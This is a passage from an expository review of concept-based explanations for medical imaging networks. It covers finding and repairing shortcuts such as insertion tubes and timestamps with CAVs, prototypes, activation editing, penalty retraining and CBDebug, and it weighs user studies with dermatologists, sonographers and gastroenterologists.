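- In the X-rays, the map of images clearly separated those that the researchers had brightened. The map of channels did not, and the example images for the relevant channels gave no hint of brightness.
- Half of the electrocardiograms in one class contained inserted noise, so relying on the noise was normal behaviour for that class. The noisy recordings formed a group but did not stand apart.
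- One prototype for "no disease" in endoscopy consisted of images with insertion tubes, yet none of the concepts listed for that prototype showed a tube.

A doctor would therefore have missed the tubes by reading only the list of concepts, but could have seen them by also looking at the prototype's images. In one case, the prototypes didn't reveal the fault either. A vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a series of patches, relied so heavily on an inserted timestamp that its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when every test image had one, yet none of its prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp.

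These results are compatible with those of Adebayo's team. Pahde and colleagues had inserted the artefacts or knew about them from earlier work, and they don't report recruiting any experts, so the people who inspected the maps presumably knew what they might find. They also found some things they had not planted, including a second kind of black circle around skin lesions. One prototype for harmless moles relied on reddened skin, which could be a diagnostic sign or a shortcut.

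### Testing a suspicion quickly

An expert who can test hundreds of ideas quickly may not need to guess the right one at the start. The doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) introduces TextCAVs, which replace the example images with a word or phrase. The method uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same activation space, and learns a linear transformation from this space to a layer of the network under study. It can then turn a phrase such as "chest tube" into a CAV and calculate directional derivatives as TCAV does. Typing a phrase takes seconds, far less time than collecting example images.

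Nicolson used TextCAVs to find a bias implanted in a chest X-ray network's data. He designed the method for engineers and warns that its explanations can be noisy, so a surprising result is a reason to investigate further. Users must also think of the phrase to type, which is easier for "chest tube" than for a blurred background.

Even a correct suspicion can be hard to confirm. In the melanoma network whose ordinary CAVs recognised rulers so well, a ruler raised the output for "malignant" in one layer and lowered it in another, according to the TCAV scores. The accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one score over the other. The CAVs for opposite clinical signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, and Nicolson concluded that the TCAV scores for clinical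 signs were not meaningful.

### From a few examples to all affected images

Most repairs require a list of the images that contain the shortcut. At half a minute per image, checking all 10,662 images in the endoscopy collection would take about 89 hours. Pahde and colleagues reduce this work by fitting a CAV to a few affected images and using it to rank the rest. Each image's reading is the product of its activation and the CAV:

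$$s = v\cdot a$$

An image with the activation (2, 1) has a reading of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 on the CAV (0.6, 0.8). An expert inspects the images with the highest readings, corrects their labels and refits the CAV.

For rulers, the ranking was almost perfect, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every layer tested. For pacemakers, the AUC varied by layer. In one network, it was 0.70 in an early layer and 0.98 in a later one. Several highly ranked but unlabelled images contained a ruler or a pacemaker, and one showed barely visible traces of a skin marker. The ranking can therefore also correct the mistakes of human annotators.

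### Editing the activations

Developers can repair a network without retraining it by changing the activations while it runs. The program measures an image's reading along the shortcut's CAV and resets it to r, the average reading of images without the shortcut:

$$a' = a-(v\cdot a-r)\,v$$

Suppose the CAV (0.6, 0.8) stands for "instrument" and clean images have an average reading of 0.5. The activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0, so the program subtracts 1.5 times the CAV, or (0.9, 1.2). The result is (1.1, −0.2), which has a reading of 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.5, the same as the average for clean images.

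But suppose the network represents a valid concept, "polyp", along the direction (1, 0). The edit lowers the "polyp" reading from 2 to 1.1, although the polyp is still in the image. The reading falls because the two directions overlap. Their dot product is 0.6, and 0.6 times the 1.5 that the program subtracted is 0.9. If the directions were at right angles, the reading would not change. Pahde and colleagues call such losses collateral damage. They mention that a skin cancer network may mix colour patterns that indicate disease with natural differences in skin tone, so removing its response to skin tone could weaken its response to the disease.

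The damage was severe in one of their skin networks, which used an inserted black circle as a sign of melanoma. Editing raised accuracy from 0.25 to 0.58 when every test image had the circle, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.42 when none did. Accuracy fell on the clean images because their readings also vary, and the program reset all of them. A variant that edits an image only under certain conditions, such as when the CAV indicates that the artefact is present, avoided most of this harm. Its accuracy was 0.59 with the circle and 0.84 without it.

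### Retraining with a penalty

Editing removes a cue but doesn't give the network a chance to learn a better one. Reveal to Revise, a procedure that some of the same researchers introduced in 2023, therefore allows for retraining. Developers reveal a shortcut, represent it with a CAV or a marked region, revise the network and evaluate it again, repeating the cycle if necessary. One way to revise the network is to continue its training with a penalty on the shortcut:

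$$L = L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification error. The term in brackets is the directional derivative from TCAV, so the loss rises whenever a small move along the shortcut's CAV changes the network's output. If the gradient is (1, 0.5), the derivative along (0.6, 0.8) is 1.0, and so is its square. Retraining could change the gradient to (0.8, −0.6), where the derivative is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A move towards "polyp" still raises the score, with a slope of 0.8. The network can keep using the valid concept because retraining has cancelled out the part that overlaps with the shortcut.

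An older kind of penalty requires someone to mark the region of the image that contains the artefact. Training then penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels in that region. This doesn't work for artefacts without a location, such as brightness.

Pahde and colleagues tried these repairs on endoscopy networks after inserting a timestamp into 10% of the training images that showed disease. Before the repair, one network, ResNet50, labelled nearly half of the normal images as diseased when a timestamp was added to them. The table gives accuracy on images without a timestamp, then accuracy when every image has one.

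| Repair | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Editing all images | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.43 |
| Editing selected images | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Penalty along the CAV | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Penalty on the marked region | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.54 |

The penalty along the CAV almost completely repaired the first two networks, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. It did not help the vision transformer, and the best alternative helped only a little. The strength of the penalty, λ, also had to be tuned separately for each network and dataset, and the chosen values ranged from 10 to 5 trillion.

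Marking regions by hand is slow, but a program can derive them from a heatmap of the CAV. In VGG16, a penalty based on these regions was nearly as effective as one based on the true location of the timestamp (0.95 against 0.96). The automatic regions were less accurate for the black circle, because the networks responded only to its edge.

All these before-and-after figures are for artefacts that the researchers inserted and then chose to remove. No doctor had to decide what to correct. Naturally occurring shortcuts would be harder to find, and also harder to evaluate, because a tube can't be added to an endoscopy image as cleanly as a timestamp can.

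### Why the explanation cannot confirm the repair

Computing the TCAV score again is not a reliable way to check a repair. In the vision transformers, retraining with the CAV penalty reduced the measured sensitivity to the shortcut's CAV to 0.00 for all three inserted artefacts, but accuracy on images with the artefact remained at 0.31 for skin lesions, 0.42 for endoscopy and 0.31 for X-rays. The networks had probably learned to use the artefact in a way that this CAV did not capture. An auditor who looked only at the concept explanation would have declared them repaired.

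The electrocardiogram network showed the opposite pattern. Before the repair, it wrongly diagnosed a thickened heart muscle in 43% of recordings that had the inserted noise but not the disease. The CAV penalty lowered this rate to 9%, and editing lowered it to 2%. However, the distance between the TCAV score and the neutral value of 0.5 rose slightly, from 0.06 to about 0.1.

The penalty trains the network to reduce the same quantity that TCAV measures, so a low TCAV score afterwards is weak evidence that the network has stopped relying on the shortcut. Testing it on images where the shortcut appears in every class, or indicates the wrong class, gives much stronger evidence.

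### Retraining towards valid concepts

Instead of telling a network what to ignore, developers can tell it what to use. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, had a language model list concepts for each of 500 ImageNet classes, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation program marked these concepts in 1,500 training images, three per class. Training then rewarded relevance inside the marked area S and penalised it everywhere else:

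$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log \Phi_p-\frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

Here Φ is the relevance, between 0 and 1, of a position p in the image, and S̄ is the area outside the concepts. Another term keeps the network's predictions close to its original ones. Without it, accuracy drops sharply.

After retraining, the average accuracy of four networks rose by 7.3 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks often get wrong, by 6.1 points on a set showing objects in unusual positions and settings, and by 0.4 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The gains on the two difficult sets were at least as large for the 500 classes that the researchers left out of the retraining, so the networks had not just memorised the concepts of particular classes.

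It is less clear that the concepts themselves are responsible. When the researchers marked the whole object instead, one network's accuracy on the difficult photographs was 24.1%, compared with 26.1% using concepts. But in other comparisons, the paper reports 24.1% and 27.8% for the same network using concepts, so a two-point advantage may not mean much. Removing the reward for relevance inside the concepts made almost no difference on these photographs, whereas removing the penalty for relevance outside them lowered accuracy by five points. Most of the benefit on these photographs seems to come from discouraging the network from using the background.

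No human expert took part. A language model can produce 1,852 concepts with little effort, but it may leave out the sign that a pathologist considers decisive, and training would then penalise the network for using that sign. Pathologists could write the list themselves, though the segmentation program would still need to find their concepts in a slide.

### Correcting a concept by hand

A concept bottleneck model lets an expert intervene in a single case. Suppose the model calculates the probability of "abnormal" from its values for "polyp", c₁, and "redness", c₂:

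$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3c_1+c_2-2)}}$$

For one image, the model gives "polyp" a value of 0.2 and "redness" 0.5. The sum is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29. The endoscopist can see a polyp, so she sets that value to 1. The sum rises to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. She sees the effect of her correction immediately and doesn't need to understand gradients to make it.

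The correction applies only to this patient. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that the same flaw will return with the next case. If the model has learned a shortcut, a correct intervention can also do harm. Suppose the model also has a concept "instrument", wrongly weighted at −2, and has missed the tube in this image, giving the concept a value of 0. If the endoscopist correctly sets "instrument" to 1, the sum falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.38.

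Interventions also depend on concept values meaning what their names suggest. In concept leakage, these values carry hidden information about the label. Suppose a model gives redness a value of 0.9 in red images without a tube and 0.7 in red images with one. A doctor would read both as "red". If the model computes the probability of "abnormal" by applying a sigmoid to 10 times this value minus 8, the probabilities are 0.73 without a tube and 0.27 with one. The model uses the tube without listing it as a concept. If the doctor confirms that the tissue is red by setting the value to 1, the probability becomes 0.88 in both cases, because her correction removes the information about the tube. Enouen and Galhotra cite earlier work on leakage and warn that leakage can hide a mismatch between the model's reasoning and the expert's.

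### Removing a concept for good

Enouen and Galhotra propose a repair that applies to every future case. An expert looks through the model's concepts and marks those that should not affect the label. A program then sets their weights to zero. But other concepts may still carry the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the removed concepts may have little other information to use. The researchers therefore retrain it with a method called CBDebug.

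CBDebug first scores every training image for the removed concepts. It then gives more weight to images in which the usual link between concept and label is broken. To find them, it shuffles the labels and trains a small classifier to distinguish the real combinations of concept and label from the shuffled ones. If η is the probability that a combination comes from the shuffled set, the image's weight is

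$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

At hospital A, 450 of the 500 healthy images and 50 of the 500 diseased ones had a marker in the corner. After shuffling, each of the four combinations of diagnosis and marker would contain about 250 images. A healthy image with a marker then has an η of 250/(250 + 450), or 0.36, and a weight of 0.56. A diseased image with a marker has an η of 0.83 and a weight of 5. With these weights, each group counts as 250 images, so the marker rule is 50% accurate on the weighted data, while the rule based on the true sign is still 80% accurate.

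CBDebug also alters some of the images with low weights. For example, it mixes bamboo into a photograph of a water bird on water and keeps the label "water bird", so that the background becomes a less reliable cue.

The researchers tested two kinds of model, one whose concepts are image patches and one whose concepts are words. The photographs contained known shortcuts, such as water behind water birds and indoor or outdoor scenes behind cats and dogs. The table shows each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the group where it did worst, typically images in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

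| Task and type of concept | Who marked the concepts | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, patches | Students | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Cats and dogs, patches | Students | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Birds, words | Students | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Cats and dogs, words | Students | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| Birds, words | Language model | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 58.3 |
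| Cats and dogs, words | Language model | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 87.5 |
| Hair colour, words | Language model | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 51.3 |

Removing concepts without retraining made every word-based model worse on these groups. The models had only 10 to 30 concepts, and most of the useful ones may have been backgrounds. Ordinary retraining restored the shortcut through other concepts. After "beach", "harbor" and "lake" were removed, the bird model started using "water".

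CBDebug raised accuracy for the weakest group in every row, and average accuracy also rose for birds and for cats and dogs. For hair colour, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, so other groups lost accuracy while the weakest group gained. Results for word-based models varied widely between runs. For example, the 51.9% for birds has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

The six students were computer science graduates, not bird experts, but the task required little expertise on birds. They agreed closely (98%) about which patches were irrelevant to the bird labels, but only about half the time when the concepts were words. Doctors might agree more often about medical terms, or might have better reasons for disagreeing.

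In the only medical test, on skin lesions, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo selected the concepts to remove. Removing them raised the AUC from 0.39 to 0.58 on images chosen to test for shortcuts. The repaired model was only slightly better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, and its AUC varied by about 0.12 between runs.

CBDebug also assumes that a concept is either relevant to the whole task or irrelevant to it. In a network that recognises many skin diseases, hair might be a distraction for melanoma but informative about a disease of the hair follicles. Even for a single class, people can reasonably disagree about whether a concept is relevant. Enouen and Galhotra treat water as a shortcut for water birds, whereas Elisha and colleagues mention it as legitimate evidence for a duck. Water helps if the network is used on images of ducks in their usual habitat, but it is misleading if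 the network must also recognise ducks away from water. Enouen and Galhotra therefore let experts keep a "spurious" concept if the experts expect it to work in practice. A hospital faces the same choice with pacemakers, which are a sign of heart trouble but not specifically of an enlarged heart. A cardiologist is better placed to make that choice than a computer scientist or a language model.

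## Do concept explanations help experts judge a network's predictions?

Even a carefully repaired network makes mistakes, so a doctor has to decide whether to accept its answer for each patient. Heatmaps have done little to improve that decision. Concept explanations could do better because they name a property, such as "polyp", that the doctor can look for in the image. But many studies of concept explanations measure whether people like them rather than whether they improve decisions.

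Preference, trust and accuracy need separate measurements. Preference is which explanation people choose or rate as most useful. Trust is the expectation that the network will help in an uncertain situation. Nicolson and colleagues distinguish it from reliance, which is how much the network's output changes a person's answer. Accuracy is how often the person's answer is right, or how close it is. People may prefer an explanation and follow the network more often because of it without becoming more accurate.

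### Larger studies with lay users

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared concept explanations with example images, a demanding alternative because anyone can look at them without an explanation method. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites this study among those in which concept explanations underperformed when people had to discover a network's bias or predict its output. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, concept explanations did only slightly better than example images.

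Furby's team ran its own experiment with 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack, a card game in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. A concept bottleneck model recommended moves from pictures of the cards. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. A strategy guide gives the best move for every hand, so the researchers could score each decision instead of counting wins, which depend partly on luck.

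Each participant played one game without the model and 14 with it. Half had a model that recommended the best move 98.9% of the time, and the other half had one that did so 81.3% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the concepts. Others could also change the concept values with sliders and watch the recommendation update, and some of these participants saw heatmaps as well. The table shows the percentage of moves that matched the best strategy, excluding the groups with heatmaps.

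| What participants saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Concepts with sliders, which they did not use | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Concepts with sliders, which they used | 83.8 | 84.3 |

Without any model, participants chose the best move 74.4% of the time. They seem to have done better when shown the concepts than with the recommendation alone, with a one-sided p-value of 0.042. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that concepts mislead players, would give about 0.08, so the evidence is only suggestive. The sliders brought no significant gain. Participants decided whether to use them, so the last two rows may reflect differences between the players.

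Blackjack also suits concept explanations unusually well. A player can add up the cards and immediately see if the model has the total wrong, and the total largely determines the best move. In medicine, two doctors may disagree about whether a lesion's border is irregular, and even a correct answer may not be enough to make the diagnosis.

Participants also rated the explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. With the accurate model, the average rating was 0.78 in the group that saw concepts and 0.74 in the group that saw no explanation. The ratings would have been a poor substitute for measuring decisions, because the group without explanations chose the best move clearly less often.

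Furby and colleagues measure trust by how often people agree with the model, which is closer to what Nicolson and colleagues call reliance. Participants agreed with the less accurate model on 74.6% of their moves, and its recommendations were right 81.3% of the time. Furby's paper instead compares agreement with the accuracy of the model's concepts, 96.4%, which makes the gap look much larger and would suggest strong distrust.

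Furby and colleagues also cite two studies in which people could influence a model. Mysore and colleagues (2023) let users edit the concepts in a system that recommends documents, and its accuracy rose by 20% to 47%. An improvement is to be expected when users edit concepts to show what they want to read, but a doctor's edits also have to be right about the patient. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let people choose which parts of an image a model should use. These participants labelled 72.7% of the images correctly, compared with 73.6% for people who received fixed predictions, and they often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

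### Predicting the network's output

Colin and colleagues (2022) measured how useful explanations are by forward simulation, in which people predict a network's output for new inputs. This test makes it harder for people to mistake an explanation that confirms their beliefs for one that teaches them something. If N is the number of new inputs, f(x) the network's output and Ψ(x) the person's guess, the score is

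$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\Psi(x_i)=f(x_i)\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the person's guess matches the network's output and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. A person who ignores the explanation and labels every image correctly scores 90%. An explanation can raise this score only on the ten images the network gets wrong, so researchers need a comparison group without explanations. In such a comparison, Fel's CRAFT helped people predict the outputs of a network that confused huskies with wolves, but not those of one that confused two kinds of fox.

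Comparing many methods in this way would take thousands of participants, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the participants with language models in *ConSim*. They explained networks that classified texts, including film reviews and tweets. Fel's team had already applied forward simulation to concept explanations with people, although Poché and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so before them.

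The language model first receives a description of the task and a global explanation, which lists the most important concepts for each class. Each concept appears as a short label or as the five words that activate it most strongly. For a film-review classifier, one concept might consist of "dull", "tedious" and three similar words and count strongly towards "negative". The language model then receives example texts with the network's outputs and, in some versions, local explanations. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts. It gets no explanation at this stage, because explaining a prediction could reveal the output.

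The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini in 24,560 combinations of dataset, network, explanation method and other settings, at a cost of about seven dollars. Scores from different settings are not comparable, since some texts are harder to classify than others. Poché and colleagues therefore treated each setting s as a vote between methods i and j:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{100}{2|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i \text{ scores lower than } j\\ 1 & \text{if they tie}\\ 2 & \text{if } i \text{ scores higher}\end{cases}$$

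Here |S| is the number of settings. If method i wins in 60 of 100 settings, ties in 10 and loses in 30, its score against method j is 130/200, or 65%. Methods that beat or equal more opponents rank higher. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, did best overall.

This ranking shows which method wins most often but not how much it helps, because a win by one text counts as much as a win by fifty. The researchers also averaged the differences in accuracy, mainly to check that they were not due to chance, and most were statistically significant. In one of their examples, singular value decomposition, another way of splitting activations, scored higher on several automatic measures of concept quality but produced concepts that were less useful for predicting the network's output, so testing usefulness directly is worthwhile.

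Poché and colleagues present their method as a way to choose which explanations to test with people. They cite earlier work in which conclusions from language models tended to agree with those from human participants. That agreement may not extend to medicine, where an explanation has to fit what a specialist knows and be understood in a few seconds. A doctor can also already see the network's output, so being able to predict it helps only if that lets the doctor recognise when the network is likely to be wrong.

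### Five studies with specialists

Specialists are harder to recruit, and studies of them are smaller. Furby's team also tested dermatologists, Nicolson's team tested clinicians who perform pregnancy ultrasounds, and Storås and colleagues surveyed gastroenterologists. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe two more studies, one of obstetric ultrasound by Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) and one of prostate scans by Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023).

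| Study | Experts | Explanation | What it explains | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashir and colleagues | 46 clinicians at six hospitals | Anatomical landmarks and image quality | Single scans | Understanding, usefulness |
| Furby and colleagues | 12 dermatology doctors and trainees | Clinical concepts with sliders | Single photographs | Ratings, agreement, accuracy |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 9 sonographers and 1 doctor | Similar parts of other scans, without named concepts | Single scans | Trust, reliance, accuracy |
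| Hamm and colleagues | 7 radiologists | Interactive concepts | Single scans | Understanding, trust, preference, accuracy |
| Storås and colleagues | 5 gastroenterologists | Heatmaps, concept heatmaps, TCAV scores and prototypes | Single images and whole classes | Opinions |

Only the endoscopy study showed experts global explanations, and it did not measure their decisions. The other four studies concern explanations of single cases. Cai and colleagues (2019) had pathologists use concepts to refine a search for similar images, so the concepts served more as search controls than as explanations of a diagnosis.

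### Ultrasound and prostate scans

Bashir's study, the largest of the five, took place in clinical settings. The clinicians judged the explanations useful in about 75% of cases, which is good evidence that they value explanations based on the landmarks they already look for. But Ud Din and colleagues do not list the study among those that measured trust or diagnostic decisions, so it cannot show that the explanations helped clinicians judge the model's output more accurately.

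In Hamm's study, the concepts improved the radiologists' understanding, their trust and the accuracy of their PI-RADS scores. PI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a finding on a prostate scan is. Hamm's is the only one of the five studies with a reported gain in accuracy from concept explanations.

Ud Din and colleagues contrast this result with the poor ratings that radiologists gave prostate heatmaps in Gulum's study, and with a companion study in which heatmaps did not improve lesion detection. They conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the heatmaps often marked the wrong place and better ones might have done well too. The review also lists Grad-CAM among the methods in Hamm's study, so concepts may not explain the whole result. With seven readers, one or two unusually good or bad performances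 could change the average considerably, and the review automatically rates studies with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

### Dermatologists who could change the concepts

In Furby's expert study, twelve participants each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then whether the lesion was malignant. The model was right about seven of the ten. All participants saw the concepts and could change them with sliders, and half also saw heatmaps.

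The participants got 78.3% of the diagnoses right, more than the model's 70%. They recognised 88.3% of the melanomas and 68.3% of the seborrhoeic keratoses. However, they all had both the concepts and the model, so the study cannot show what either contributed or whether these specialists would have done equally well on their own.

Participants who also saw heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the others. Each group made 60 diagnoses, so the difference is four correct diagnoses. Given how much individuals varied, the true effect of the heatmaps could plausibly range from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 17.

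Seven of the twelve participants used the sliders, on 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Participants agreed with the model's original label in 65.6% of these cases and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped participants adjust their trust, because 65.6% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%.

A similar percentage does not show that participants trusted the right predictions. Suppose a model gets seven of ten diagnoses right, and a doctor accepts seven of its answers. The doctor gets all ten diagnoses right by accepting the seven correct answers, but only four by accepting four correct answers and the three wrong ones. The participants also chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them because they already disagreed with the model. Those who used the sliders at least once were right about as often as those who never did (78.6% and 78.0% of the time).

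The dermatologists' corrections generally made the concept values more accurate. But only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's label, and its labels did not become more accurate overall. By contrast, Koh and colleagues (2020), who introduced concept bottleneck models, found that the model's accuracy rose when a program replaced wrong concept values with the true ones. The dermatologists typically changed two or three of the 22 concepts on an image, and they may have chosen the ones that matter most to a dermatologist. If the model gives those concepts little weight, correcting them has little effect on its diagnosis.

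This mismatch isn't necessarily harmful. If a doctor corrects an important sign and the diagnosis stays the same, she learns that the model doesn't use that sign as she does, and she could reasonably give its answer less weight. The study was too small to show whether participants drew this conclusion, or whether it made them more accurate.

### Sonographers and learned examples

The participants in Nicolson's study estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging age by eye was new to them. They assessed 65 images three times, with at least a day between sessions. In the first session they worked alone, in the second they saw the network's estimate, and in the third they also saw its explanation.

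The network compares parts of an image with parts of its training images. The explanation shows these matches to indicate that "this looks like that", so the fetus is probably of a similar age. This is a concept explanation only in a loose sense, because nobody has named the features that the matching parts share.

Without help, the participants were wrong by 23.5 days on average. The network's estimate reduced this error to 15.7 days, and the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. Participants always saw the explanation last, so practice could also account for some of that difference.

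The effect varied widely between participants. With the explanation, the error fell for six of them, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. These ten changes give a 95% confidence interval for the average effect that runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. If the true average improvement is 1.4 days and other clinicians vary as much as these did, a study would need about 80 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

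To measure reliance, the researchers calculated the weight of advice, which compares how far a participant moved with the distance to the network's estimate:

$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{revised estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{network's estimate}}$$

If a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, sees the network's estimate of 26 and changes her answer to 27, the weight of advice is 3/4. The average was 0.65 when sonographers saw only the network's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation, which is not a significant difference.

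Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if a participant moves towards the network's estimate when it is better than her own first one, or does not move towards it when it is worse. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of the images when participants saw only the estimate and 69.2% when they also saw the explanation, again without a significant difference. By this measure, a participant can over-rely on the network and still improve her estimate. Suppose the true age is 28.5 weeks, the sonographer first says 30 and the network's estimate is 26. Her own estimate is closer, so moving to 28 counts as over-reliance, although it reduces her error from 1.5 weeks to half a week.

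Trust did not increase either. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was significant. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates. After the study, they were less willing to use such programs in their practice (3.5, down from 4.3).

In his thesis, Nicolson concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they do not match the way users make decisions. The later article treats this mismatch as a hypothesis, and the participants' comments support it only in part. One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and their error rose by 4.4 days. But the participant whose error rose the most found it interesting to see how the program reached its conclusions. Another found the explanations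 very confusing but did no worse.

A simpler account is that the explanations changed how often participants deferred to the network. The network was wrong by only 9.4 days on average, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. The participant who lost interest had accepted the network's estimate for 97% of the images before seeing explanations and accepted it for 69% afterwards. Another participant's acceptance rate rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. That gain would disappear with a less accurate network. Even with the explanations, the participants did worse on average than if they had copied every estimate.

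Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, with a correlation of 0.74. Other studies of doctors did not find this link between preference and accuracy. Neither age, experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use them to decide who should see explanations.

### Five gastroenterologists and one missed shortcut

Storås and colleagues sent their five gastroenterologists a questionnaire with several explanations of the endoscopy network. Grad-CAM and CRP explained its predictions for single images, while TCAV scores and two displays based on PCX explained whole classes. One display was a map of the prototypes, and the other was a grid showing how much each concept matters for each prototype.

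| Explanation | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 4 | Doctor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | Positive | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Positive |
| CRP heatmaps | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| TCAV scores | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Prototype map | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive for developers | Positive |
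| Prototype grid | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive for developers | Positive |
| Preferred | Grad-CAM | Prototype grid | Grad-CAM or CRP, depending on the task | None | Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together |

The table does not support Ud Din and colleagues' claim that these doctors preferred concept explanations to gradient-based ones. Only Doctor 2 chose a concept explanation alone, and CRP heatmaps received fewer positive ratings than Grad-CAM. Their review also counts the study among those that measured trust and diagnostic decisions, although the doctors diagnosed no patients. The review's favourable account of concept explanations is based on only six studies, so an error about one of them matters.

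Three of the five specialists liked the TCAV scores, which shows that specialists can disagree about them, but five people are too few to estimate how common each view is. Even if the five were a random sample of gastroenterologists, the share of all gastroenterologists who like the scores could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The doctors' reasons are more informative than the counts. Doctor 3 would use Grad-CAM to detect a lesion and CRP to characterise it, so the best explanation may depend on the task as well as the person. Another participant warned that a network need not rely on the same parts of an image as a doctor does. If a heatmap marks an unexpected area, the doctor may lose trust in a correct prediction.

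The TCAV scores matched the doctors' expectations but didn't reveal the effect of insertion tubes. In the pasting test, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal ones rose from 0.949 to 0.967. The CRP heatmaps did link instruments to the label "normal", but no one asked the doctors to look for shortcuts, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed this one.

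The paper is inconsistent about where TCAV and CRP disagree. In one passage, they disagree about how important instruments are for the class "normal", but a few sentences later they disagree only about the class "abnormal". The difference matters to doctors because a tube that counts towards "normal" leads to missed lesions, whereas one that counts towards "abnormal" leads to false alarms. The pasting test supports the first passage for insertion tubes.

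Both effects may exist. CRP linked instruments marked with the number 20 to the label "abnormal". For bright white instruments, the most relevant concepts did not show an instrument. The researchers also used different channels to represent "instrument" in normal and abnormal images. A single CAV could combine such channels so that their effects cancel out. For example, if it gives two channels a weight of 0.71 each, and the gradient of the "normal" score is 0.4 for one and −0.4 for the other, the directional derivative is zero. Storås and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the classifier may have estimated the concept's direction poorly.

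The prototypes were more useful to the experts. The doctors recognised most of them as particular findings, diseases or parts of the digestive tract, and largely agreed on what they showed. They also noticed that polyps stained with blue dye formed a separate group. One doctor pointed out that computer tools often mistake a polyp for a new one when its appearance changes during a procedure, and the map suggested that this network could have the same problem. Developers could then test whether it does.

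Such knowledge could also help a doctor judge single predictions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an abnormality. At the accuracy measured on unaltered images, the network labels about 770 patients normal, and 11 of them (1.5%) have the abnormality. If every image shows a tube, and it has the same effect as a pasted one, the network labels about 817 patients normal, and 43 of them (5.3%) have the abnormality. A doctor who knows this should look again when the network labels an image with a visible tube "normal". None of the five studies tested whether experts use a global explanation in this way.

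## Can experts learn something new from a network's concepts?

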